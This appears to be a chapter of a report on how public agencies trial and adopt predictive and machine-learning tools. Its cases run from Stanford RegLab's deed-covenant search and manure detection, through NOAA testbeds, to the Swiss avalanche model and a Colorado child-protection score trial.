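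Overall, inspectors found burrows at 48 of the 100 blocks, about the same rate as when they respond to complaints. That rate could still be valuable if most blocks without complaints have far fewer rats. To find out, the city would have had to inspect some randomly chosen blocks as well, but the team wanted to limit wasted visits.

Being inside the agency didn't prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake easy to discover, because the pest-control office had room for 100 extra inspections and finished them in six weeks. Casey and colleagues then published the failure under their own names, which makes their account easier to trust than most.

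### A Stanford search tool that a county uses

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) works with federal, state and local agencies and depends on philanthropic donations. Its engineers, social scientists and lawyers can work on an agency's problem for longer than a summer team can.

One of RegLab's longer partnerships was with Santa Clara County in California. A 2021 state law requires counties to find and strike out racial covenants, which are clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. Courts have not been able to enforce these clauses since 1948, but they remain in the records, and the county has 24 million documents to search. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2025) describes how RegLab and a collaborator at Princeton trained an open language model to recognise the clauses. The model searched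 5.2 million pages and identified about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants.

County staff review the model's findings, and the county's lawyers must approve each redaction. By the time of the paper, they had confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants. This is better evidence of use than a developer's description of a rollout because the lawyers had to act on each result, although the figure still comes from the partners.

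The model made no false identifications in its first test, on 739 pages. In the full archive, it also flagged some deeds from the 1970s that *banned* racial discrimination, because its training data contained no such clauses. In response, the team discarded results where the model's confidence was below 75%. In a random check of 200 of the remaining results, two were wrong.

Surani and colleagues calculate that the search took six days and cost $258, while one person would have needed almost ten years and $1.4 million. The later journal version raises the figures to 7.2 million pages, seven days and $356. The manual estimate assumes one minute per page at California's minimum wage. The model's cost covers computing but not the researchers' time, and the six days can't include converting the scanned pages to text, which alone took 215 hours. Even with generous allowances for both, the saving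 is large.

The project also avoided most of the maintenance that other tools need. Old deeds don't change, so the county could search its archive once, without a live data feed or yearly retraining. The county already had a legal duty to do the work and a procedure for reviewing the results, and the model replaced only the search, which was the slowest part. Stanford RegLab offers the trained model free to other jurisdictions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but each of them still has to supply readable records and lawyers.

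RegLab also built a tool to find outdated reporting duties in San Francisco's laws. The tool listed every report the city's codes require, and the city attorney's office then asked departments which ones they could do without. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025) proposed deleting or merging 174 reports, or 36% of those the city could amend. Mission Local (2026) reported that the Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four in July 2026.

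Some supervisors objected that the ordinance contained too many changes for one vote, and one used a chatbot to work out what the ordinance did. Another opposed auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The board restored several reports before the vote, including some on domestic violence and sexual harassment. The tool had made the reports easy to find, but the board had to make a political judgment about which ones the public still needed.

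### A Stanford model that Wisconsin's regulator doubted

A third RegLab project stalled at the agency that tried it. In February and March, Wisconsin generally forbids large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure on any field, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ones, because it can wash into rivers. The state's Department of Natural Resources learns of violations mainly through complaints. In *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) report testing a model designed to detect freshly spread manure in satellite images. In the winter of 2023, the Stanford team ran the model and sent the results to the department, whose staff discarded obvious mistakes and followed up on the rest.

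| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Satellite images searched | 40,995 |
| Possible cases sent to the department | 533 |
| Cases that field staff followed up | 123 |
| Cases in which they confirmed manure | 64 |
| Clear violations | 11 |

Staff confirmed manure in 52% of the model's detections that they followed up, but only 9% were clear violations. In 27 of the 64 confirmed cases, the farmers had reportedly spread the manure before 1 February, when it was still legal, and older images supported at least 18 of these claims. Most of the others involved farms with fewer than 1,000 animal units, which the ban doesn't cover, and a satellite image doesn't show which farm the manure came from.

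Complaints normally lead the department to only one or two violations a winter, so finding 11 was a big improvement. But staff doubted that the tool was worth adding to their routine unless it could distinguish legal from illegal spreading. They also worried about losing farmers' trust. Some suggested repeating the exercise every three to five years, mostly because it had started useful conversations about the rules.

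An advocacy group, the Environmental Law and Policy Center, tried the same model that winter and wanted to continue. Its observers drove about 4,300 miles and found manure on 93 of the 284 fields they could see from the road. The group counted finding legal spreading as a success, because legal spreading can pollute rivers too and the group campaigns for stricter rules.

RegLab had developed the model with this campaign group, and the department joined only when the researchers were planning the 2023 trial. The label, manure on a field, therefore suited the group's question better than the department's. Earlier talks with the department might have revealed the problem, though perhaps not a solution. The code and the trial data are public, but the department would have to pay for new satellite images and find staff to run a tool that its specialists doubted.

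### Turning research into a product

A company that can sell a tool has a reason to maintain it after the research money runs out. *Environmental Resilience Technology* (2023) describes an attempt by the consulting firm Deloitte and the University of Colorado Boulder to turn wildfire research into tools that can be sold. They call their method a research-to-commercialization model.

They first interviewed 26 people whose decisions affect fires or their consequences, from emergency responders and land managers to insurers and utility companies. In a table, they recorded each decision, who makes it, who pays for it, which tools that person uses and what information is missing. From this they wrote 39 "user stories", each a sentence that links a decision to the information it depends on. They then scored nine kinds of data analysis on whether people wanted them, whether a business could sell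 them and whether they were technically feasible. Deloitte led the commercial scoring and the university led the technical scoring.

The partners built demonstrations of the three highest-scoring analyses, using a 2021 Colorado fire that destroyed more than a thousand homes. One filtered social media posts about the fire, another predicted how quickly people would evacuate, and the third forecast yearly fire hazard up to 2070.

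This process would probably have caught the problem in Wisconsin, because it involves finding out what a decision requires before building the final tool. But the university was already developing the nine analyses, so the interviews could change which of them went forward but were unlikely to lead to something entirely different. The partners also scored their own ideas.

The paper concludes that such partnerships need to agree on who owns the intellectual property and exactly what each side will deliver, because academics and consultants work differently and earn different rewards. It adds that they need a way to publish the science while protecting the company's proprietary information. Ownership also matters to an agency that wants to use the result, which could lose the tool if the company owns the code and too few other customers buy it. The Colorado demonstrations had not reached the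 stage of selling a product, so they show how partners can choose one but not whether a fire service would pay for it.

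## Testbeds and trial seasons alongside forecasters

Weather and avalanche services have a more formal route from research to daily use than most public agencies. They usually run a new model alongside the existing method and let forecasters try it, sometimes for a whole season, before anyone relies on it.

### Why forecasting suits trials

Forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Stations, radar and satellites record the weather whether or not anyone issued a warning, so selective labels cause much less trouble than they do in inspections. Warnings also don't change the weather, whereas a social worker's visit may prevent the event a model predicted. A service can therefore run two methods for months and score both on the same days, without withholding anything from the public.

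Forecasting services routinely score their forecasts, so comparing a new model with the old one takes little extra work. Many also do their own research. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs research laboratories as well as the National Weather Service. The Swiss snow and avalanche institute SLF, in Davos, employs both the researchers who build models and the forecasters who write the national avalanche bulletin.

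These advantages don't guarantee adoption. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have tried many statistical methods for forecasting avalanches, but that forecasting services adopted very few. *Data-driven models used in operational avalanche forecasting in Switzerland* (van Herwijnen, Mayer and colleagues) attributes this to a lack of input data, models that didn't work in other regions, and missing information about snow layers.

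### Readiness levels and testbeds

NOAA rates the maturity of its projects on a scale of nine readiness levels:

| Level | Stage | What the project has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Research | Basic research, then research aimed at a use |
| 3–5 | Development | A proof of concept, then successful tests in a laboratory and in a realistic setting |
| 6–7 | Demonstration | A prototype that works in a test setting, then in near-operational conditions |
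| 8 | Demonstration | A finished system that works in the users' own environment, with training and documentation complete and the users' approval |
| 9 | Deployment | Routine use |

A backtest would take a model to about level 4. Level 8 covers the work that university researchers get the least credit for, and a project can't pass it unless the people who will use the tool take part. A high level means only that a tool works when its users run it, and doesn't prove that their forecasts have improved.

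Much of the testing for the middle levels takes place in a *testbed*, a standing programme in which working staff try experimental tools under realistic conditions. NOAA has thirteen testbeds. In the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, forecasters and researchers work together for several weeks each spring, when severe storms are common. In sessions on forecasting, they rate the previous day's experimental forecasts against radar images and storm reports, then use the experimental models to forecast the next storms. In sessions on warnings, forecasters follow storms with the new tools and write practice warnings that never reach the public. Researchers watch, ask forecasters why they made each decision, and collect ratings. A few days are usually enough to find out whether a tool is too slow or confusing for a forecaster tracking three storms at once.

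### A week of simulated wildfires

Baring, Hatchett and colleagues (2025), in *Fire Weather Testbed Evaluations #002–004*, describe in detail one session held in June 2024 at a newer testbed in Boulder, Colorado. It focused mainly on the Next Generation Fire System, software that searches satellite images for the heat of new fires. The satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and send an image every one to five minutes, though each pixel covers about two kilometres. NOAA and the University of Wisconsin had a prototype running in 2021, and the National Weather Service began using it experimentally in 2023.

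Detecting a fire early helps only if someone can respond to it. The National Weather Service can't issue a fire warning unless another authority requests one. Its Norman office therefore formed joint teams with the state forestry services of Oklahoma and Texas, in which meteorologists and fire managers assess a fire and agree on a warning. The teams issued their first warning in March 2022, and issued 20 in two days during the Texas Panhandle fires of February 2024.

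The testbed was designed to find out whether this would work elsewhere. It brought together nine people from North Carolina, Florida, Kansas and California, and grouped the meteorologists with fire managers from their own state. On the first day they filled in a survey and practised with the tools. For the next three days they worked through two past fires a day, replayed at their original speed. The meteorologist saw satellite images and detections while the fire manager, sitting opposite, received invented field reports, and they shared a chatroom. If the fire manager decided on a warning, the meteorologist drew its area on a map. Each day ended with a survey and a discussion. On the last day the two professions met separately, so that participants did not have to criticise the other profession in front of its members.

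Participants valued the detections as a safety net. They asked for documentation of how the software finds fires and for a way to confirm that a fire agency had received an alert. Their larger concerns were who had the authority to issue a warning, whether the public would confuse it with an evacuation order, and how a busy office would keep a joint team going.

The evidence came from surveys and discussions with nine invited people, which can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. Testbed staff were also developers as well as evaluators, because they had built the plug-in that put the detections on the forecasters' normal screens. The plug-in made the test more realistic and removed an obstacle to adoption, since NOAA could then send it to ten forecast offices for further trials. Separating developers from evaluators more strictly would probably have made the evaluation more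 independent but slowed the rollout.

### From experimental to round-the-clock use

Firefighters began using the system before it was official. PreventionWeb's *NOAA unveils powerful convergence of AI and science* reported growing use across the country less than a year after the testbed session. In early 2026, SciJinks, NOAA's educational site, still called the system's data portal experimental, although meteorologists sent to large wildfires regularly used the detections. According to SciJinks, Watch Duty, a charity that publishes checked wildfire information, said the system was often its first signal of a fire in rural areas and sometimes its only one.

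Experimental services can be unreliable. In August 2026, CIMSS, the university institute that helped build the software, warned on its *Next Generation Fire System* website that a fault in the campus cooling system could cut off the data without notice. It directed users to NOAA's own portal instead.

On 3 December 2026, NOAA announced that the system was in operational use 24 hours a day, more than five years after the first prototype. It had cost an estimated $3 million to build. State officials in Oklahoma credited it with detecting 12 fires before any other source during an outbreak in 2025, and a preliminary analysis concluded that the quick response probably saved property worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate depends on how far the fires would have spread before someone phoned them in, which nobody observed. Pavolonis, the project's manager, reported in slides that the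 system detected one Californian fire 10 minutes before the first emergency call. How much a 10-minute lead helps depends on how windy and damp it is. The transition isn't complete, because detections from a second group of satellites, which are polar-orbiting, are due to become operational in 2027.

### How the Swiss avalanche model works

Switzerland held a longer trial on live forecasts. Avalanches kill more people there than any other natural hazard. At 5 pm each day in winter, SLF publishes a bulletin that rates the avalanche danger in every mountain region as low, moderate, considerable, high or very high. Forecasters had always decided these ratings themselves, using measurements, weather forecasts and reports from the field.

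According to Sciena's *AI*, the institute's director started a project in 2019 to predict the levels with machine learning. SLF researchers and forecasters worked on it with the Swiss Data Science Center, a national body that helps scientists use such methods. The centre's grant paid for developing the model and also for putting it into service, which few research grants do.

The team used twenty years of records from automatic weather stations. It also used simulations by SNOWPACK, a physical model that calculates how layers of snow build up and change. From these it trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. For each station, the forest gives a probability for each danger level, and the level with the highest probability becomes the prediction. The team also calculates an average:

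expected danger = 1·P₁ + 2·P₂ + 3·P₃ + 4·P₄

where P₁ to P₄ are the probabilities of levels 1 to 4. If the model gives level 3 a probability of 40% and level 4 one of 60%, it predicts level 4, but the expected danger of 3.6 shows that the decision was close. The formula stops at 4 because level 5 was so rare that the team merged it with level 4.

The researchers trained one version of the model on the levels published in the bulletin, and it reproduced the forecasters' tendency to err on the side of caution. They trained another on a smaller set of levels that experts had checked afterwards, and the forecasters chose this version for the live trial. This choice reduced the label bias before the trial began, although the checked levels were still human judgements.

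### The winter in which forecasters began to use it

Sources give different dates for the model's introduction. Van Herwijnen and colleagues say the forecasting service started using it in the winter of 2020–21. Sciena reports that a model first joined the forecasters "at the table" in 2024. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues give the most detailed account. They had to know exactly when the model could first have influenced the bulletin, because any influence would have spoiled their test.

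| Winter | What the forecasters did with the model |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | One forecaster monitored its live predictions, and nobody used them for the bulletin |
| 2021–22 | All forecasters could consult it |
| 2023–24 | The team tested a version that drafts a forecast for every region |
| 2024–25 | The bulletin software counted its draft alongside the forecasters' own |

Consultation therefore began in the winter of 2021–22, after one winter of shadow running. The ETH Board's *Artificial intelligence for avalanche warning systems* gives the same date. The earlier date refers to the shadow run, and the later one probably refers to the drafting version. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, confirm that this version was still separate from the bulletin software in 2023–24.

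Forecasters began consulting the model daily about two years after the project started, and the model gained a formal role roughly three years later. Van Herwijnen and colleagues say that research usually takes longer to reach forecasters, and credit the speed to close collaboration with them. Using the model also carried little risk for the forecasters at first. In the early routine that PreventionWeb describes, they each assessed the danger independently, agreed on a forecast at a 3 pm briefing, and only then looked at the model's prediction.

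### How often the model agreed with the bulletin

During the shadow run, the model made predictions on 138 days. For the slopes and elevations that the bulletin marked as most dangerous, it gave the same level as the bulletin in 70% of cases. Predicting "considerable" every time would have matched about 39%. When the two differed, the model was usually one level lower, and it was two levels off in about 2% of cases.

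The bulletin is also a forecast, so the model was not necessarily wrong in the 30% of cases where the two differed. van Herwijnen and colleagues point out that local observers agree with the regional forecast only about 75% of the time. In 2023–24, Winkler and colleagues compared the drafting version with the bulletin on a finer scale, which divides most levels into three steps. The two were within one step of each other in 88% of cases, compared with 95% for two human forecasters.

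The model matched the forecasters well in snowstorms but less well where an old, weak layer lay buried in the snow, a danger that can last for weeks after the last snowfall. At a station above Davos in February 2021, the model's expected danger fell quickly from 3 to 1.5, while the forecasters lowered their level gradually over the month. Either the model had missed the weak layer or the forecasters were too cautious, and comparing the model with the bulletin can't show which.

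### Model and human forecasts against recorded avalanches

Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, compared model and human forecasts with real avalanches. They used forecasts issued over three winters, 2022–23 to 2024–25, and records of 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 set off by people. They tested the danger-level model and two newer models, one that predicts whether the snow is unstable enough for a person to trigger an avalanche and one that predicts natural avalanches.

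Nobody records all the slopes where no avalanche occurred. The researchers therefore chose 709 reference points in the Alps, mostly at random, to represent ordinary conditions at similar elevations. They sorted the forecasts into categories from safest to most dangerous and calculated for each

relative ratio = share of all avalanches in the category / share of all reference conditions in the category

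If a category contains 5% of the reference conditions but 40% of the avalanches, its ratio is 8. A good forecast has a very low ratio in the safest category and a very high one in the most dangerous. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the sizes of each model's categories to those of the human forecast.

For natural avalanches, each step up the forecasters' scale typically multiplied the ratio by about 2.2. The factor was 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. For human-triggered avalanches, the factor was between 1.53 and 1.67 for the forecasters and just under 1.5 for the models. The forecasters' lead was small but statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the natural-avalanche model.

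Techel and colleagues conclude that the models are almost good enough to be used on their own in a country with as many weather stations as Switzerland. But the forecasters had seen the models' output, which may partly explain why they did better. They also knew about recent avalanches and what observers had found in the snow, information the models didn't have. The study therefore can't show how well the forecasters would do without the models, or how well the models would do with the forecasters' information.

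The results for human-triggered avalanches are also less certain, because many skiers read the bulletin and stay home when the danger is high. That leaves fewer people on the slopes to trigger avalanches, which probably explains why the human forecast's ratio fell in the top category.

Nearly all of these results come from the institute that built the models and writes the bulletin. It has published its data and code, so others can check the calculations.

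### What the explanations were good for

Pérez-Guillén and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a score among a model's inputs, to find out why the model made its predictions. The five most important inputs for every danger level included the amount of new snow over the past three and seven days and the depth to which a skier would sink. Inputs that describe the stability of the snow had much less influence. This fits the model's weakness with buried layers and gave the researchers a reason to try better measures of stability in the next version.

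The explanations also helped locate an error in the data. In mid-March 2021, the snowfall forecasts for three successive days added up to 40 centimetres, but the three-day total, which included measurements, was 59. The weather model had predicted too little snow, which made the danger forecast too low. The version that used measured snowfall came closer to the bulletin's level 4.

*Integrating automated avalanche detections for validating and explaining avalanche forecasting models*, a separate analysis by Pérez-Guillén, Simeon and colleagues, examines a very large avalanche that sensors detected shortly before 11 am on 28 January 2021. The model gave danger level 4 a 77% probability, mainly because 34 centimetres of snow had fallen in one day and 70 in three, which are reasons that would make sense to a forecaster. But the model used measurements up to noon, more than an hour after the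 avalanche, so the result shows that it correctly classified the conditions as dangerous, not that it forecast them.

The researchers suggest that such charts could help forecasters interpret the model and could be used to train new staff. They didn't test either idea, and the experiments with fraud analysts and job counsellors suggest testing both before adding the charts to the daily routine. So far the explanations have clearly been useful to the model's developers.

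### What forecasters do when the model disagrees

Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at SLF, told *World of Science* (Hartl, 2025) that an unexpected prediction makes him ask whether he or the model has missed something. If observers have just reported large avalanches, he trusts his own assessment, because the model doesn't have that information. The decision is harder with buried weak layers, where the model often lowers its danger estimate sooner than the forecasters do. The team hasn't yet worked out how much weight to give the model in that situation.

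The forecasters' discussion now starts from the median, or middle value, of three levels, which the bulletin software calculates from two forecasters' proposals and the model's output. The model can therefore affect this number only when the two forecasters disagree. They can also exclude the model when they are fairly sure it is wrong, for instance after rain has fallen as high up as the weather stations. Anyone who disagrees with the median then has to persuade the others, ideally with data.

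Winkler and colleagues originally described taking the mean. If both forecasters propose a 3 and the model a 2, the mean is 2.67, or a low 3, while the median is 3. The median protects the bulletin from one badly wrong proposal, including a human one, but the model has no effect when both forecasters make the same mistake. Techel told Hartl that the method depends on every member of the team being competent. It works best if they also make different mistakes, which he believes they do. But the model learned from past human assessments, so it may repeat some of the forecasters' errors.

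The arrangement gives the forecasters a fixed way to use the model without requiring them to follow it. The software displays each proposal separately, so any disagreement is visible.

### AI weather models become operational

Large weather centres have taken a similar approach with machine-learning models that forecast the whole atmosphere. Traditional models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. The new models learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and they repeat that step to forecast several days ahead.

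The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services, made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the system beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. On 1 July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

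Before the launch, ECMWF trained the model on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then refined it on the starting conditions of the centre's own forecasts from 2016 to 2022. Its archive holds the model's forecasts from February 2024 onwards, a year before the launch. The centre also displayed experimental forecasts from other developers' models, including Google DeepMind's and Huawei's, until it introduced the second version of its own model.

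The new system runs alongside the older physics-based model rather than replacing it and, as ECMWF explains in its newsletter, needs that model's analysis of current conditions as a starting point. Some of the evaluation came after the launch. The average scores had justified making the system operational, but a system with good average scores can still miss a storm. ECMWF wrote that running the system operationally would let the centre begin to learn from forecasters how it handles individual events.

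NOAA introduced three such models on 17 December 2025: one that produces a single forecast, one that produces a set of forecasts, and a hybrid that combines that set with its physics-based counterpart. According to NOAA, they grew out of a research project called EAGLE. For the set, the agency adapted Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to its own data. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the adapted model gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the traditional set, and that the hybrid did better than either set alone in early tests. In a statement accompanying the announcement, NOAA's head claimed better accuracy for large-scale weather and the tracks of tropical storms. That claim doesn't cover how well the models predict a storm's strength or a local downpour, which matter more to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

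The agency has kept testing and revising the models since then. In June 2026, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public web pages that score all three, so anyone can see whether the models are getting worse. Outsiders can't do this for the British benefit-fraud model. But the pages appeared six months after the launch, so even a service that checks its forecasts every day didn't have everything ready at the start. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) gives 27 July as the date of the first upgrade to the single forecast.

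NOAA could adopt a company's model fairly quickly because it already had a live feed of observations, computers that run day and night, and forecasters who were used to comparing several models. Most agencies that want to rank families or factories by risk would have to set up all of the equivalent support themselves.

### Slow, rare and disputed outcomes

Puerini, in *National Approach to Wildfire Data and Technology*, recommends that American wildfire agencies copy the weather service's testbeds, shadow forecasts and readiness levels. Fire detection is similar enough to weather forecasting for this to make sense, since a fire either was or wasn't burning at a given place. The main difficulty is that fire services are spread over many organisations, which RAND's proposed coordinating body is meant to address. The approach is harder to apply to child protection or benefit fraud, where the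 outcomes themselves cause problems.

Some outcomes take a long time to observe. If a council wants to predict whether a closed case will return within 12 months, a one-year shadow run takes two years to score in full. By then, the staff, the forms or the law may have changed.

Rare outcomes make even a completed trial hard to interpret. Suppose a council handles 500 cases a year, 10 of them escalate, and the model identifies six of those. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Avalanche forecasters have the same problem with the highest danger levels. The Swiss model merges levels 4 and 5, so on 28 January 2021 it could only predict level 4 for the part of the Alps that the bulletin put at level 5.

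Disputed outcomes are the hardest problem. An avalanche danger level is also a matter of judgement, but the Swiss researchers could check it against avalanches that people saw or sensors detected. A council's records mainly show what the council did about a child, so scoring a model against them every day would mostly measure how well it predicts the council's behaviour.

Other parts of this approach depend less on outcomes. A council could give pairs of social workers old referrals, with only the information on file that day, and compare their decisions with and without the score. That would reveal confusing displays and unclear responsibilities before any family was affected, much as the simulated fires did. It wouldn't show which decisions were better, since the file records only what happened after the original one. The council could also ask staff to record their own judgement before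 they see the score, and agree in advance on how much weight to give the score when the two disagree. Unlike three forecasters at a briefing, a social worker often has to decide the same day with one supervisor, so taking the median of several opinions may require more staff than the office has.

Small agencies could share the cost of a trial, as weather services share the cost of ECMWF. If 20 councils like the one above tested the same model together, they would have about 200 escalating cases a year instead of 10. If the model again detected 60% of them, the plausible range for its detection rate would narrow to 53% to 67%. The councils would first have to agree on what counts as an escalation and record it the same way.

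## Whether the tools change decisions and outcomes

Even a joint trial by 20 councils would measure only how well the model predicts which cases escalate, not whether social workers who see the predictions make different decisions or whether any child is safer as a result. A few research teams have tested these effects with officials making real decisions, mostly in American child protection and criminal courts.

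### Access, consultation, decisions and outcomes

People who say a tool "works" may mean that staff have access to it, that they consult it, that they decide differently because of it, or that the people it is meant to help end up better off. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

Suppose a child-protection office receives 1,000 reports and gives its staff a risk score for 500. Staff look at the score in 400 cases. In 40 of these, they decide differently than they would have without it, visiting 20 families they would have left alone and leaving alone 20 they would have visited. As a result, four children avoid an injury. In a press release, the office could truthfully cite 500 families, 400 consultations, 40 changed decisions or four prevented injuries. The number of visits is unchanged, so an auditor who counted only visits would conclude that the tool had no effect.

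Usage logs can show whether staff consult a tool, and surveys like the one about the American wildfire dashboard can show whether they like it. The field test on hazardous waste compared ways of choosing sites but did not examine how inspectors respond to an optional list.

A backtest can't measure whether a tool changes decisions or outcomes, because officials made the decisions in its records without seeing the score. For example, if the model gives a high risk score to a child whom nobody visited and who was later injured, the backtest counts that as a correct prediction. It can't show whether a worker who saw the score would have visited the family, or whether a visit would have prevented the injury.

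A randomised trial of access can measure both. Researchers let chance decide which cases come with a score, so the two groups of families are alike except by luck, and then calculate

effect of access = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

The first average includes cases in which nobody looked at the score, so it is the right one for an agency that can offer a tool but doesn't force anyone to use it. Comparing consulted cases with the rest would mislead, since staff may look up the score mainly for the families that worry them. If access makes no difference unless somebody consults the score, researchers can divide the effect of access by the share of cases in which staff consulted it. In the example, access prevents 0.8 injuries per 100 families and staff consulted the score in 80% of cases, so consultation prevents 0.8/0.8, or one injury per 100 families whose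 scores were consulted.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to read the new reports and decide which families to investigate. They investigated about 30%. The county did not contact most of the other families, who often never learned that anyone had reported them.

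The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. The developers had trained a form of logistic regression on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, and the model had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Workers could have looked up nearly everything it used, but they had only minutes for each family.

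Households were randomly assigned to have their scores available or not, and stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Many families are reported repeatedly. If researchers had instead randomized each meeting, a family reported three times would have had a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of having its score shown at least once, and the two groups would have hardly differed by the end. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues had this problem, was also disrupted by the pandemic, and was too weak to detect effects on children.

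Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but didn't require it. Teams recorded a score in their notes for 73% of the cases where one was available, but they may have consulted it in more cases because workers could forget to write it down.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records from the whole state, which neither the tool nor the workers could see. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report so as to leave out check-ups that the investigation itself had prompted:

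| Kind of hospital visit | Per 100 children without access | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.34 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if access had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes meets that standard. Grimon and Mills emphasise the 21% fall in injuries. Given the uncertainty they report, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An earlier version of the paper, with the same number of children, put the fall at 29% (Grimon and Mills, 2025).

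The evidence is somewhat stronger when the six measures are combined into one index of harm. Access lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much children typically differ), with a p-value of 0.046. Dividing by the 73% consultation rate gives about 0.07 for the cases in which workers recorded a score. For comparison, children whom the authorities removed during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than other children. The researchers had listed the six measures before the trial but not how they would combine them. Other methods of combining them gave similar results, with p-values no higher than 0.10.

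Most of the benefit seems to have gone to a few children in great danger. Without access to the tool, 1.5% of children were among the worst 1% of the whole sample on the index. With access, about 0.6% were, or roughly 20 fewer children. Grimon and Mills hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but their estimate of the savings depends on it. At $62,500 in public costs for each maltreated child, 20 fewer maltreated children would save $1.25 million. Building the tool and running it for two years cost about $280,000. Many of these children may already have been maltreated, which would make the saving smaller.

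A fault in the tool made the score temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up for 11% of the children who should have had one. These children did about as well as those without access, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

### Why workers didn't simply follow the score

Access to the tool didn't change the overall rate of investigation. With or without it, workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, even though the score predicted harm well.

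They had several good reasons. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. The law doesn't allow an investigation when the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, however long the family's record. Workers had seen examples of both cases in training. Many high-scoring families were also well known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

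The child at highest risk also may not be the one a visit would help most. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of harm that a further visit would reduce to 38%, because the agency is already doing what it can. Another child has a 15% risk that a first visit would reduce to 5%. A worker with time for one visit would prevent more harm by seeing the second child, despite the lower score. Grimon and Mills think workers were making this kind of judgement.

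The trial provides evidence that workers made better choices about which children to investigate when scores were available. Among children who were not investigated, those with available scores later did better on the index of harm, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigations can't explain this difference, so unless it is due to chance (it was significant only at the 10% level), workers must have been better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Among children who were investigated, the share found by investigators to have injuries rose from 6% to 11% when scores were available. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so the increase is unlikely to be because they looked harder.

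Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for an explanation. With the score available, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

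This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect on children. The screen listed a score for every child in the household, which might by itself have led workers to mention siblings. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the benefit may also have come from any reminder to think about the family's history, whatever the score. A trial could test this by showing some teams a one-line summary of the history without a score.

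Workers in other places may use a score differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. A log would still record those scores as consulted.

### Would obeying the score have worked better?

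The score predicted harm, but workers didn't follow it, so they may have wasted some of its value. The law didn't allow a trial group in which the score alone determined whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

The researchers knew the outcomes for children about whom the workers and the algorithm would have agreed. For the others, they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, if workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless each extra visit prevented an implausibly large amount of harm. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the estimate gives no reason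 to replace the workers but doesn't prove that they would have done better than the algorithm.

A less drastic rule would require an investigation whenever the score is very high. When workers could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only about 0.1 when workers could see it. Such a rule might have helped a county whose workers had no score, but workers who had the score were already finding most of these children.

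Leaving the decision to the algorithm would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than workers investigated on their own. Grimon and Mills found no evidence that the extra investigations would have reduced harm to children in those groups.

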